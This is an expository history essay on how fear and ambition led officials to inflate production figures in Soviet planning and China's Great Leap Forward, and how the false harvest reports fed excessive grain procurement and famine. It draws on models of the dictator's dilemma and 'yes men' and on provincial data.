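# Fear-driven misreporting to autocrats in the Great Leap Forward and Soviet planning

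## How figures reached the ruler and why officials falsified them

In the Soviet Union and Mao Zedong's China, planners in the capital decided how much grain, steel or cloth each part of the country should produce, and officials further down reported how much it had produced. Many of those reports were false. Party secretaries exaggerated harvests, and factory directors recorded goods their factories had not made. The top leadership in Moscow or Beijing, usually called the Centre, based grain deliveries and the next plan partly on such numbers. Upward misreporting, meaning false reports by subordinates to the superiors who judge them, happens in any large organisation. In these two states, however, officials could lose their careers or their lives for reporting poor figures, and peasants could starve when inflated harvest figures led the state to demand too much grain.

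### Targets down, reports up

In 1928 Joseph Stalin's government began the first Soviet five-year plan, a schedule of output for the whole economy, weighted towards coal, steel and machinery. Similar plans followed until the end of the Soviet Union. The state planning committee, Gosplan, worked out the totals. Ministries divided these among their branches, which divided their shares among factories. Each factory director then had a plan target, the quantity his superiors ordered him to produce in a given period. From 1929 the state forced most peasants into collective farms, which received targets too.

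The Chinese Communists adopted much of this system in the 1950s. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to move faster than it allowed. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) dates the turning point to November 1957, when Mao declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Officials merged farms into large "people's communes". About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, most of them for rural iron and steel works and other heavy industry, or for the cities. Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete with one another for economic results.

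Each level of government added up the figures it received from the level below and reported the total upward, through the same hierarchy that passed targets down. Fan and colleagues write that Beijing relied exclusively on provincial officials for grain output figures. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices, and during the Leap the local statistical bureaus answered to local leaders. Xue Muqiao, a former director of the national bureau, advised its provincial heads to report whatever would please those leaders and to keep the real figures to themselves in case the central government later asked for them. If they followed his advice, many provincial offices held accurate figures while Beijing worked from false ones.

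Leaders had no other reliable way to discover the error. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers reported record harvests. When leaders from Beijing toured the provinces, local officials staged what they saw.

False figures caused harm through procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain or other produce to the state at prices the state set. Soviet collective farms owed such deliveries, and China made the state the sole legal buyer and seller of grain in 1953. According to Fan and colleagues, Beijing calculated what each province owed from its projected output, which depended heavily on the previous year's output. It then considered industry's needs and how easily a province could ship grain, so areas near railways and large rivers faced the highest demands. Meeting the procurement target was a key political task for local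 officials, and some met it with grain that peasants needed to survive.

Suppose a country harvests 200 million tonnes and the state wants 30 percent. It takes 60 million and leaves 140 million in the villages. If officials report the same harvest as 374 million tonnes, the state takes 30 percent of that figure, or 112 million, and the villages keep 88 million for food, seed and animals. The state then takes more than half the actual crop, although nobody at the Centre has decided to do so.

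### The two famines

Both countries suffered mass famine within a few years of collectivising their farms. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 was worst in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the grain lands of southern Russia. Most estimates of the death toll are between about five and eight million. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft used Soviet archives to estimate 5.5 to 6.5 million deaths.

Estimates of deaths in the Chinese famine of 1959–61 vary much more widely. Fan and colleagues cite demographic studies from the 1980s that give 16 to 30 million. They themselves count deaths above the average rate of 1955–57, and get about one million in 1958, 4.08 million in 1959, 10.12 million in 1960 and about two million in 1961, or roughly 17 million in all. Later writers put the total far higher, with the journalist Yang Jisheng estimating 36 million and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million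 or more. Much of the disagreement is over which death rate to treat as normal and how many unregistered deaths to allow for. Unregistered deaths are hard to estimate because the officials who inflated the harvests also covered up the deaths.

### Why a subordinate lies

A county secretary might have a target of 100,000 tonnes of grain and a harvest of only 70,000. If he reports the true figure, he will be punished for failure, whereas a false report brings praise, perhaps promotion, and some risk that an inspector will find him out. He gains by lying whenever the chance of exposure, multiplied by the penalty for fraud, is smaller than the penalty for failure plus the reward for success. In both countries that chance was often low, because the officials best placed to expose him also stood to lose from an audit. His superior at the prefecture had his own target to meet, and the provincial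 leader above them could report success only if the counties had done so.

In 1958, Chinese officials saw colleagues punished for caution and rewarded for supporting Mao. Mao attacked the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun for "rightist conservatism" until they publicly confessed to having been too cautious. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, lost his post over his doubts. Ke Qingshi, who had strongly backed Mao, was promoted to the Politburo, the party's inner leadership. Fan and colleagues interpret these cases as a warning to the whole party that any departure from Mao's position would be punished.

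Fear and reward can both lead officials to inflate figures, but they should produce different patterns. A frightened manager needs only to be safe, so his false figure will probably stop at or just above the target, and he should lie less often when the penalties for failure soften. An ambitious official has reason to go well past the target, because promotion goes to whoever beats his neighbours, and he may lie as readily under a mild ruler as under a murderous one. Fear can also discourage falsification. If the state shoots people for fraud but only reprimands them for a shortfall, a terrified official will report the shortfall. The motive therefore has to be established case by case, both for grain in 1958 and for plan fraud in Soviet factories, where managers added fictitious output so that the plan would appear complete.

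### Small lies and hidden grain

Modest exaggerations at each level of reporting can compound into a huge national error. China's leaders believed that the 1958 harvest was at least 375 million tonnes, but a later recalculation found about 200 million. If a report of 200 million tonnes passed through six levels (production team, brigade, commune, county, prefecture, province) and each added 11 percent to the figure it received, the total would grow to 222, 246, 274, 304, 337 and finally 374 million tonnes. The reported figure equals the true one multiplied by (1 + *a*)ⁿ, where *a* is the share that each level adds and *n* is the number of levels. The 11 percent rate is invented, chosen to end close to the leaders' figure, and real padding was much less even from place to place.

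A ruler who suspected all this could try discounting, or correcting the report downward for expected inflation. If he knows that six levels have each added 11 percent, he can divide the reported 374 million tonnes by 1.87 and recover the true figure of 200 million. But he has to guess the rate, and small errors in the guess compound with each level. A report of 374 million tonnes implies a true harvest of 279 million at 5 percent a level, but only 146 million at 17 percent. The same report could therefore come from a country that is tolerably fed or one that is starving.

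Worse, the ruler may correct the figures in the wrong direction. Peasants and farms also understated their grain to keep some of it. Factory managers similarly hid spare capacity, because planners tended to base next year's target on this year's result. A figure can be understated at the bottom and then padded on the way up. Suppose the villages in the illustration hide a tenth of the crop and declare 180 million tonnes, and the six levels then pad as before. The Centre now reads 337 million, still far too high. A ruler who has heard that peasants hide grain will rightly suspect deception but conclude that the real harvest is larger than 337 million, and he will send men to search barns when deliveries fall short. Both Stalin and Mao at times blamed poor deliveries on hidden grain, so knowing that reports were false did not by itself protect anyone.

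### The dictator's dilemma

The best-known name for the ruler's side of this problem is the economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", the insecurity that every dictator feels about how much support he really has (Wintrobe 2001). This insecurity comes from his own power, because the more his subjects fear him, the less they will say that might displease him. He then knows less about what they think and has more reason to be afraid.

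*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins in December 1989, when the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled for him, speaking from a balcony in Bucharest. He had drawn cheers in the same square in 1968, but this time people jeered. Film of the event shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

Their model turns the dilemma into a short calculation. The ruler is popular with probability *p*. If he is popular, the public cheers. If he is unpopular, the public cheers anyway with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression because people grow more afraid to show what they feel. After hearing cheers, a sensible ruler should believe that he is popular with probability

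*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

If *p* is 0.4, cheering raises the ruler's estimate from 40 percent to 87 percent in a mild regime, where *q* is 0.1, but only to 43 percent in a harsh one, where *q* is 0.9.

This is Wintrobe's argument, but Gehlbach and colleagues do not accept that a harsher dictator is always less secure. Repression has a second effect, because a ruler who already maintains a large security force can mobilise it at little extra expense. A very repressive ruler distrusts displays of support, so he mobilises whether or not there is a threat, and survives. Under mild repression, the support is probably real, and his opponents reach the same conclusion and leave him alone, so no dilemma arises. The danger lies at intermediate levels of repression, and only for rulers who were not very likely to be popular in the first place. Such a ruler gambles that the support is sincere,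 while the opposition gambles that it isn't. A partly honest election can ease his position, because winning one persuades opponents in a way that staged applause cannot. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), adds the paradox that manipulating information by such non-repressive means can allow a ruler to repress more.

The model is about a dictator's popularity. If it is applied to harvests, *q* becomes the chance that a failing province reports success, and as *q* approaches one, a report of success stops conveying any information. The dictator's safeguard in the model, putting troops in the streets, applies less well to grain. Troops will protect him even if he has misjudged his popularity. The nearest equivalent in grain policy would have been to take less from every province as a precaution, which would have meant giving up part of the industrial programme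 he wanted the grain for.

### Yes-men

Subordinates can have reason to misreport even without terror. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, asked why employees of an ordinary firm tell their bosses what the bosses already think. In his account, the firm reasonably wants to pay people for effort. If a worker's job is to find something out and his supervisor has no objective measure of how well he has done it, she can only compare his findings with her own opinion. A worker who knows this will shade his report towards what he thinks she believes.

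In Prendergast's model, as Fan and colleagues summarise it, an intelligent supervisor expects subordinates to shade their reports and allows for it, so her decisions are not systematically biased, but she still loses information. Suppose an official always reports the midpoint between the harvest he saw and the harvest he thinks the minister expects, and that his report reads 260. If he thought she expected 320, he saw 200. If he thought she expected 280, he saw 240. The minister knows her own expectation but not his guess at it, so she cannot work out which harvest he saw. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether and keep its workers honest, and that the wish to conform is likely to shift decisions towards the top of the firm.

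Mao seems to differ from Prendergast's supervisor. Fan and colleagues suggest that he knew the reports were somewhat inflated but allowed for too little of it because he wanted the Leap to be working. On this reading, his error came partly from yes-men and partly from his own hopes.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, challenge Prendergast's result. They argue that a well-designed contract can remove the trade-off by securing both hard work and truthful reports. That may hold for a firm, whose employees can take it to court, but it is much less plausible for a dictatorship. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, stress that a ruler who faces few constraints also has trouble making credible promises. Mao could have promised not to punish officials for honestly reporting bad figures, but no official could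 have held him to it.

### Loyalty against competence

Wintrobe and Prendergast examine what subordinates will say but not how they are chosen, which is Egorov and Sonin's subject. Egorov and Sonin write that dictators, almost as a rule, end up in an informational vacuum among loyal but incompetent subordinates, even though a ruler needs good information to stay in power.

In their explanation, bad advice and repression reinforce each other. A ruler who expects death or prison if he falls has a lot to lose from betrayal, and a capable adviser is a more dangerous traitor because someone who can judge a harvest can also judge whether a rival is likely to win. So the ruler picks people he trusts over people who know things. Their advice leads to worse policy, and he answers the resulting discontent with more repression. He then has even more to lose, since a leader who has killed his opponents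 can expect less mercy from whoever replaces him. The theory's main attraction is that each step is rational for the ruler, so it can explain disasters that look senseless in retrospect without assuming he was vain or stupid.

China in 1958 only partly fits this pattern. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun understood the economy well enough to resist the pace that Mao wanted. Mao made them recant, so he did not have to replace them with incompetent officials, and Zhou remained premier. Mao thus kept competent people close to him but lost the benefit of their knowledge. The difference between silencing experts and replacing them may have little effect on the quality of the figures, but it matters a great deal if a ruler later wants the truth, because he can let silenced experts speak again but cannot learn the facts from loyalists who never knew them.

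Egorov and Sonin describe two other broad sources of information for a ruler who distrusts his officials. He can let newspapers and citizens speak freely, but then his subjects read the same bad news that he does and may act on it together. He can rely on secret services, but then he has to share power and spoils with them. Egorov and Sonin report, from their earlier research with Sergei Guriev, that dictators without much oil tend to allow more press freedom, apparently because they need the state to be run well, while those with oil revenue can stay in power without knowing much about their countries. Stalin and Mao refused to allow a free press, so they were left with the secret police, personal envoys and their own suspicions.

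## China's 1958 harvest, reported at nearly twice its size

In December 1958 the Chinese government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, about double the previous year's. The real harvest was roughly 200 million tonnes. That was a decent crop for the time, since *大躍進中的糧食問題*, a study of grain during the Leap, puts output in the 1957–58 grain year at about 195 million tonnes. Thousands of officials together invented the other 175 million tonnes. Their superiors had made it clear months before the wheat was ripe that they should err on the high side.

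### Targets before the harvest

Mao pressed his attacks on Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun at party conferences in Nanning, Chengdu and Wuhan in early 1958. In Henan, a large farming province in central China, the same quarrel had begun the year before. *吳芝圃與河南大躍進運動* (Xu 1998) describes how its party leader, Pan Fusheng, planned in spring 1957 to reward higher farm output. That August the governor, Wu Zhipu, denounced the plan as capitalist, and the provincial committee dropped it. The two men had been at odds since they disagreed over appointments during a merger of provinces in the early 1950s, so Wu had personal as well as doctrinal reasons to attack. He later replaced Pan, and Henan set the pace for the rest of the country. When colleagues criticised him over the famine, Wu said he owed the province's fifty million people a debt he could never repay.

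Targets rose at the same time. Chinese officials measured yields in jin per mu, and 100 jin per mu equals 0.75 tonnes per hectare. In Huaiyang county, Henan, the subject of Li Xuefeng's *淮陽縣「大躍進」運動研究* (2007), farmers averaged 290 jin of grain per mu in 1957, or 2.2 tonnes per hectare. That December the county committee demanded 400 jin for 1958, a rise of 38 percent in one year, followed by 600 for 1962 and 800 for 1967.

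Mao's own ambitions were larger. In October 1957 he called for 2,000 jin (one tonne) of grain per person within five years, according to the historian Li Huaiyin, quoted in Chinese History for Teachers' *Great Leap Forward Overview*. For a population of around 650 million, that meant a harvest more than three times the actual one.

### The race for record yields

On 8 June 1958 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, reported that a cooperative in Suiping county, Henan, had harvested 2,105 jin of wheat per mu (15.8 tonnes per hectare) from a trial plot. It was the first of the impossible yields that newspapers publicised that summer, which were called satellite claims after the Soviet Sputnik of 1957. The sociologist Lu Huilin notes in *Comment les « spoutniks » sont montés au ciel* (2007) that the world record for wheat was then 1,497 jin per mu (11.2 tonnes per hectare).

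Fan and colleagues give this first record as 2,015 jin, but Lu's figure of 2,105 is very probably right. Lu cites the newspaper report and its date, and the Chinese version of his article, *“卫星”是如何上天的* (2008), gives the same number and adds that the plot measured five mu. The 2,015 looks like a copying error that swapped two digits. Either figure would have beaten the world record by a third or more.

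Four days later the same cooperative claimed 3,530 jin. Between early June and mid-November the *People's Daily* and the state news agency Xinhua reported 39 agricultural satellites. The table lists some of the best known, taken from Lu and from Fan and colleagues.

| Date in 1958 | Place | Crop | Jin per mu | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Suiping, Henan | Wheat | 2,105 | 16 |
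| 23 June | Gucheng, Hubei | Wheat | 4,689 | 35 |
| July | Xiping, Henan | Wheat | 7,320 | 55 |
| 22 September | State farm in Qinghai | Wheat | 8,585 | 64 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 3,275 | 25 |
| 31 July | Yingcheng, Hubei | Rice | 10,591 | 79 |
| 13 August | Macheng, Hubei | Rice | 36,957 | 277 |
| 5 September | Lian county, Guangdong | Rice | 60,437 | 453 |
| 18 September | Huanjiang, Guangxi | Rice | 130,435 | 978 |

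A harvest of 200 million tonnes from the 128 million hectares under grain in 1958 averages about 1.6 tonnes per hectare, or a little over 200 jin per mu. Good rice land yielded more, and early rice in Huanjiang normally gave 685 jin. Lu notes that Chinese breeders set a genuine world record for hybrid rice in 2001, at 2,393 jin. The Guangdong claim of 60,437 jin, the last in Fan and colleagues' list, was 25 times that. The Huanjiang claim was more than double the Guangdong one. It would mean 98 kilograms of grain per square metre, enough to cover the field with threshed rice at least 15 centimetres deep.

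Officials in Huanjiang had a field to show visitors. According to a local memoir that Lu quotes, they dug up nearly ripe rice from more than 18 mu and replanted it tightly on a plot of little more than one mu. At normal yields, that gave them about 13,000 jin. To reach 130,000, they repeatedly carried the weighed grain out and brought it back to the scales. Transplanting and repeated weighing were the two standard methods of inflating yields. In Macheng, a photographer photographed four children standing on top of the rice.

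Higher officials demanded such results. In June the Yunnan provincial committee told its counties to pull up "white flags", Mao's term for backward, bourgeois thinking. An official given a white flag might face criticism, suspension or dismissal. The province gave one to Dali prefecture and sent four inspection teams to its 15 counties and towns. The prefecture's leaders called in the county secretaries, had them sign challenges to one another, and ranked the counties with red, blue and white flags. Leaders in Chuxiong prefecture praised one county for 10,000 jin of rice and 100,000 jin of maize per mu, then set the other counties quotas for satellites.

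At lower levels, the pressure was sometimes physical. In Yingcheng county, Hubei, a township secretary summoned about 150 cooperative leaders and asked for a volunteer to grow a single sweet potato weighing 10,000 jin, or five tonnes. Nobody volunteered or dared to object. The meeting ran from six in the morning until five the next morning, without food or rest, until one leader, Secretary Zhang, gave in. He planned to drain a reservoir, fill it with manure and plant one seedling in it, but his father and two uncles talked him out of it. Lu found few other cases in the records he read of peasants openly defeating such a scheme. Honest reporting was riskier. In Linzhang county, Hebei, leaders asked village officials at a meeting for their yields and had the officials of four villages arrested overnight for giving true figures.

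The size of a claim, even one as large as 130,435 jin, is weak evidence of whether fear or ambition produced it. The earlier reasoning that frightened officials stop near the target while ambitious ones go far beyond it doesn't hold well in a contest like the one over the Yunnan flags. When superiors punish whoever comes last, the safe figure depends on what the neighbours report, so even a timid secretary has to keep up with the boldest. The Linzhang arrests are good evidence of fear, as Wu Zhipu's career is of ambition.

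Peasants were harder to convince than superiors. In a rhyme from Hubei, they mocked a boastful cooperative director for wanting 1,100 jin from a mu, when no one as far back as the Tang dynasty had harvested even 1,000. Local officials responded by holding "debates". The party committee of Liling county, Hunan, boasted that over nine-tenths of the county's adults had spent more than a month debating a target of 1,500 jin, until the population accepted it. People who kept doubting risked a political label that could send them to prison.

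The methods that officials credited for the satellites spread to ordinary fields, where they did damage. Very deep ploughing buried the fertile topsoil under barren earth. One Hunan county demolished 115,136 rooms of housing to use the old mud walls as fertiliser.

### Qian Xuesen's article

On 16 June 1958, eight days after the Suiping claim, the *China Youth Daily* printed a short article under the name of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had returned from the United States in 1955. It argued that sunlight sets the final limit on a crop's yield. If plants could use 30 percent of the solar energy that reaches a field, and a fifth of what they grew was edible, a mu might yield more than twenty times the roughly 2,000 jin that newspapers were celebrating. That is over 40,000 jin, or 300 tonnes per hectare.

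The method is reasonable, but the 30 percent is far too high. In theory, plants can convert at most about 5 or 6 percent of sunlight into plant matter, and crops in the field usually convert around 1 percent. At 1 percent, the same calculation gives about 1,300 jin per mu, which is an excellent but possible yield.

Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, later wrote that he had asked Mao how someone who grew up on a farm could believe in yields of 10,000 jin or more. Mao replied that he had read Qian's article and trusted the scientist. So the article probably had some influence on him, although this is one man's recollection, and Mao had an obvious interest in sharing the blame with a famous physicist. The article can't have played a larger role, because by mid-June Mao had already humbled the cautious planners and the first claims were in print. Qian took those claims as his starting point. At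 most, his article made the much wilder figures of August and September easier for Mao to accept.

### Inflation by province

The satellite plots were tiny, so they added almost nothing directly to national output. The damage came when officials also exaggerated the output of whole counties and provinces. Fan and colleagues compared the 1958 figures that 22 provinces sent to Beijing with later figures for the real harvests and found that all 22 had exaggerated.

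| Province | Reported (million tonnes) | Real (million tonnes) | Excess as share of real harvest | Excess as share of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% | 75% |
| Gansu | 10.0 | 3.4 | 195% | 66% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% | 64% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Guizhou | 9.0 | 5.3 | 71% | 42% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% | 12% |

The inflation rates that Fan and colleagues quote are percentages of the real harvest, so Shandong's 308 percent means that it reported about four times what it had grown, and Sichuan's 100 percent means that it reported double. The last column, calculated here from the same figures, gives the share of each report that a planner in Beijing, who had only the reports, would have had to subtract to find the real harvest. That share was 75 percent for Shandong but only 12 percent for Jilin. Fan and colleagues suggest that Jilin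 came out as the most "honest" province because it specialised in heavy industry.

At least one row of their table contains an error. It gives Hunan's real harvest as 24.55 million tonnes, but the largest provincial harvest in the same draft for any year from 1954 to 1966 is 22.455 million. A mistake in converting jin to tonnes probably doubled both of Hunan's figures, which would not affect its inflation rate of 83 percent. With or without that correction, the 22 provinces together reported about two and a quarter times what they had harvested.

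Lu, who relies on a 2001 study by Li Ruojian, counts eight provinces that exaggerated their harvests by more than 100 percent, and Fan and colleagues count eleven. The difference seems to arise because Fan and colleagues added figures from provincial statistics for Shandong, Yunnan and Guangdong, all of which were above 100 percent. The two studies agree on Gansu and Henan.

### Statisticians under local command

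The local statistical bureaus should have caught errors of this size, but they answered to the leaders whose results they measured. Zhao Shengzhong argues that they gave in for political reasons, according to a summary of his research in *編者按*, an editors' note in a Hong Kong journal. The Leap was both an economic programme and a trial run for the transition to communism, so the party could not let it fail, and statisticians had to produce figures that proved it a success.

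Xue Muqiao's advice to keep two sets of figures protected bureau directors from their local superiors at the time and from Beijing later. But the private figures could help only if a central leader asked for them, and asking meant admitting doubts about the harvest. Their accuracy is also uncertain, because provincial bureaus got their data from the counties, and by the autumn of 1958 even an honest director might have had little reliable data to set aside.

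### The vice-premier's discount

The national harvest estimate rose through the year. In August the Politburo announced after meeting at Beidaihe that the harvest would reach 300 to 350 million tonnes, 60 to 90 percent more than in 1957. At the end of September Xinhua reported more than 350 million. On 16 November Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao the estimate that became official.

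Tan knew that the reports were inflated. His total of 425 million tonnes came from four regional conferences, and the provinces had already cut the figures from their prefectures and counties by between 10 and 30 percent. His report acknowledged that some places exaggerated and others hid grain. It called 425 million fairly reliable and, as Fan and colleagues relate, guaranteed at least 375 million even in the worst case. The government published the lower number. (Lu writes that the leadership decided to publish 425 million, but that was the internal estimate. Time magazine, reporting China's public claim, gave 375 million, and remarked that city dwellers had just had their grain rations cut.)

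If 425 million tonnes remained after cuts of 10 to 30 percent, the original local reports totalled between 470 and 610 million. Reaching the true figure of 200 million would have taken a cut of 58 to 67 percent. Tan took off another 12 percent as a final margin of safety, but his guaranteed minimum of 375 million was still 88 percent too high. He had started from the reports and taken off what seemed a prudent amount. He had no price, survey or independent count to help him see that the cut needed to be far larger.

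In August 1959, the government lowered its figure for the 1958 harvest to 250 million tonnes, which was still a quarter too high. That same month, Mao disgraced his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Leap. The government also lowered its targets for 1959, but the exaggeration continued. Time's *Red China the Numbers Game* reported that autumn that Beijing was already announcing that it would beat the new targets. Peking Review (1959), the government's English-language magazine, credited the communes with a bigger summer harvest than in 1958 despite bad weather, but total grain output fell by 15 percent that year. The figure of 200 million tonnes for 1958 appears in an official history of the grain system published in 1988, which Lu cites.

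### Why a better discount would also have failed

Even if Tan had guessed the national total correctly, he would still have had to divide it among provinces whose officials had lied to very different degrees.

Two hypothetical provinces each report 20 million tonnes, but one exaggerated as much as Shandong and harvested 4.9 million, while the other exaggerated as little as Jilin and harvested 17.6 million. If Beijing knew that the national harvest was 200 million tonnes rather than the reported 375 million, it could multiply every report by 200/375 and credit each province with 10.7 million. A 30 percent levy would then take 3.2 million tonnes from each.

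| | Province inflated like Shandong | Province inflated like Jilin |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harvest (million tonnes) | 20 | 20 |
| Real harvest | 4.9 | 17.6 |
| Harvest after uniform discount | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Levy at 30 percent | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Levy as share of real harvest | 65% | 18% |
| Left in the province | 1.7 | 14.4 |

Across the two provinces, the state takes 6.4 million tonnes out of 22.5 million, or 28 percent, which looks moderate in the national accounts. But the province that exaggerated has lost two-thirds of its food. With Tan's actual margin of 12 percent, the levy would have been 5.3 million tonnes, more than the province's whole crop.

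A uniform discount also gives honest officials a reason to lie. If the leader of the second province reports his true 17.6 million tonnes, Beijing reads it as 9.4 million and concludes that he has failed. To get credit for the real harvest, he has to report 33 million. Beijing could avoid this only by setting a separate discount for each province, but that would require already knowing each province's real harvest, which would make the reports unnecessary.

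### Decisions that rested on the figures

By autumn 1958, Mao and his colleagues were worrying about what to do with a supposed grain surplus. The *People's Daily* debated how to use it, according to an article from the Association for Asian Studies, and the state turned some food land over to cotton and tea. Mao proposed sowing less grain to rest the soil. The grain area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. At the average 1958 yield, those 12 million hectares would have produced nearly 19 million tonnes, though the loss was smaller if farmers gave up their poorest land first. The decision to plant less grain depended on the false harvest more plainly than any other decision of these years, because a country with barely enough grain would not cut back on planting it.

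The movement of workers into industry had other causes as well. Mao had wanted rapid industrialisation since before the first satellite, and recruitment would have been heavy even with honest figures. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that the state recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities in 1958, about twice the industrial workforce of 1957. The harvest reports made it seem safe to go further. At Beidaihe the leaders decided that the food problem was solved and that industry was now lagging, and they ordered steel output to double within the year. Another 23 million rural workers moved to the cities in 1959 and 1960. Li Ruojian (1999), in *大跃进时期的城镇化高潮与衰退*, puts the population of China's cities and towns at 99.5 million in 1957 and about 130 million in 1960. The workers who moved stopped growing grain and began to eat from the state's supply.

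In 1959 the state took 14.5 percent more grain than in 1958, or 10 percent more by another figure in Fan and colleagues' draft, from a harvest 15 percent smaller. On either figure, the share of the crop that left the villages rose by about a third. Procurement failed to fall with the harvest partly because of long contracts. Li Longhu (2016), in *Food and Entitlement*, studied a district of Guizhou province where a five-year agreement beginning in 1958 fixed procurement on a high base, which officials had derived from overestimated output. The state sold some grain back to the villages, but too little, because so much had already left the district. How much a province exaggerated its harvest was a poor guide to its death rate. Guizhou overstated its harvest by only 71 percent, much less than Shandong, yet it was among the three provinces with the highest death rates.

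In Guangxi, the home of the record rice field, officials could not collect as much grain as the exaggerated harvest reports implied. *廣西反瞞產運動的成因和影響* (Wang, 2019) describes how they concluded that peasants were hiding grain and launched campaigns to find it.

An and colleagues used provincial data to estimate how these policies affected later harvests. They attribute 51.7 percent of the collapse in grain output to excessive procurement, which left peasants too hungry to work properly on the next crop, 28.6 percent to the diversion of labour and other resources, and 16.2 percent to bad weather. These estimates come from a statistical model and explain the fall in output, not the deaths. They also cannot isolate the effect of false reporting. In An and colleagues' theory, a planner who wrongly believed that collective farms were far more productive would have taken too much grain and too many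 workers even without false reports. The claims of 1958 then appeared to confirm this belief.

China's grain exports are harder to explain without the false figures. Net exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 2.7 million in 1958 and 4.2 million in 1959, the highest of any year in the 1950s and 1960s. At 200 kilograms a head, the grain exported in 1959 would have fed some 20 million people for a year. Fan and colleagues find no jump in world prices or trade crisis that would explain the increase, and conclude that the leaders did not know how little grain there was. Others dispute how ignorant the leaders were, since internal Xinhua reports of hunger deaths were reaching senior officials by January 1959, as Li Ruojian notes in *大饑荒形成過程中的體制失敗*. China exported another 2.7 million tonnes net in 1960 and began large imports only in 1961.

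## The Lushan meeting and the hidden famine in Xinyang, 1959–1960

By late February 1959 the state had not collected all the grain it expected from the record harvest of 375 million tonnes announced in December. If that figure was correct, the missing grain had to be in the villages. In *Speech At Cheng-chow* on 27 February, Mao (1959) told colleagues that peasants almost everywhere were "concealing production and dividing it among themselves".

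### Missing grain and a request for the truth

Mao blamed the peasants less than the way officials ran the communes. The communes had taken pigs, tools and savings from the villages without paying, and he thought this had frightened people into hiding what they had left. He wanted to give more control back to the production brigades, the units below the commune. This view was fairly sympathetic to the peasants, but it still assumed that the false harvest figures were true. In the same speech he called doubts about the achievements of 1958 completely mistaken, which ruled out the simpler explanation that the grain had never existed.

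In *Mao's Great Famine*, Dikötter describes villagers who did hide grain, and slaughtered their animals, when the communes took over their property. But the announced harvest was nearly twice the real one, so searching for hidden grain could not have closed the gap. The leadership still asked for more. According to Dikötter, Mao pressed for procurement of up to a third of all grain at a conference in Shanghai in March.

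In early 1959, two senior leaders visited the provinces to see conditions for themselves. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, travelled to Hunan and concluded that officials had inflated the output figures, according to Alexander's *The Great Famine*. Chen Yun went to Henan and found the provincial officials out of touch with the villages. Neither visit led to a serious change of policy.

On 29 April Mao wrote to officials at every level from the province down to the production team. In the letter, Mao (1959), in *Intra Party Correspondence*, told them to ignore instructions from above when they set their production targets and to consider only what was possible. If a field had yielded 300 jin per mu last year, another 100 or 200 would be very good, and talk of 800 or more was bragging. They should report exactly what they harvested. He admitted that many false statements had come from pressure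 above, and promised that honesty would in the end benefit the honest man himself. (The text comes from a Red Guard publication, so the wording may not be exact.)

The advice was sensible, but an official who followed it took a considerable risk. A team leader who ignored the commune's target was defying the commune secretary, who still judged his work and could have him punished. Mao had also asked for honesty about the coming harvest without withdrawing the figure for the last one or offering an amnesty for earlier lies. A county secretary who had reported 400 jin in 1958, when the real yield was 200, now had to confess to fraud or explain how his yields had halved in a year.

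Low figures also drew suspicion because officials had been hearing from Mao himself since February that peasants were hiding grain. A secretary who reported a poor harvest could appear to be helping them. Mao had also humiliated Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun for their caution only a year earlier, so most officials had good reason to wait for someone else to tell the truth first.

Mao kept encouraging people to tell the truth. In *Several Important Instructions*, dated 29 June and 2 July, Mao (1959) asked for a book about good people, including stories of some who had "upheld truth". Within three weeks he was attacking one of his own ministers.

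### Peng Dehuai's letter

In July the leadership met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. The mood was cheerful at first. In Time's *No Dissent*, a participant recalled expecting the Central Committee, the party's governing body, to correct the previous year's radical policies. Peng, who had commanded the Chinese forces in the Korean War, wrote privately to Mao on 14 July.

In the letter, Peng (1959) began with the successes of 1958 and then turned to the shortcomings. He wrote that the campaign to smelt steel in small village furnaces had brought losses as well as gains, wasting labour and materials. Exaggeration was widespread, and newspapers had printed incredible claims. The leaders had overestimated the grain harvest, so they thought they had solved the food problem and could turn to industry. Peng attributed these errors to inexperience and to "petty-bourgeois fanaticism",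 a Marxist phrase for getting carried away. He excused his frankness by comparing himself to Zhang Fei, a rough-mannered warrior in a famous Chinese novel.

He did not mention that people were dying of hunger, ask the state to take less grain, or hold Mao personally responsible. He also wrote that grain and cotton output had certainly risen by 30 percent in 1958, when grain output had actually risen by less than 3 percent. Although he was the leadership's boldest critic that summer, he still believed the harvest was about a quarter larger than it was.

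Mao had the letter circulated among the other leaders and answered it in a speech on 23 July. In *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) spoke of a temporary shortage of vegetables, soap and hair-grips. He accepted the main responsibility for the steel campaign, which had sent ninety million people to the furnaces, and called it a catastrophe. He told his audience to correct him if they found faults in him and rejected the claim that nobody could contradict the Chairman. But he also said that he always attacked people back when they attacked him, though he had learned to listen for a week or two first.

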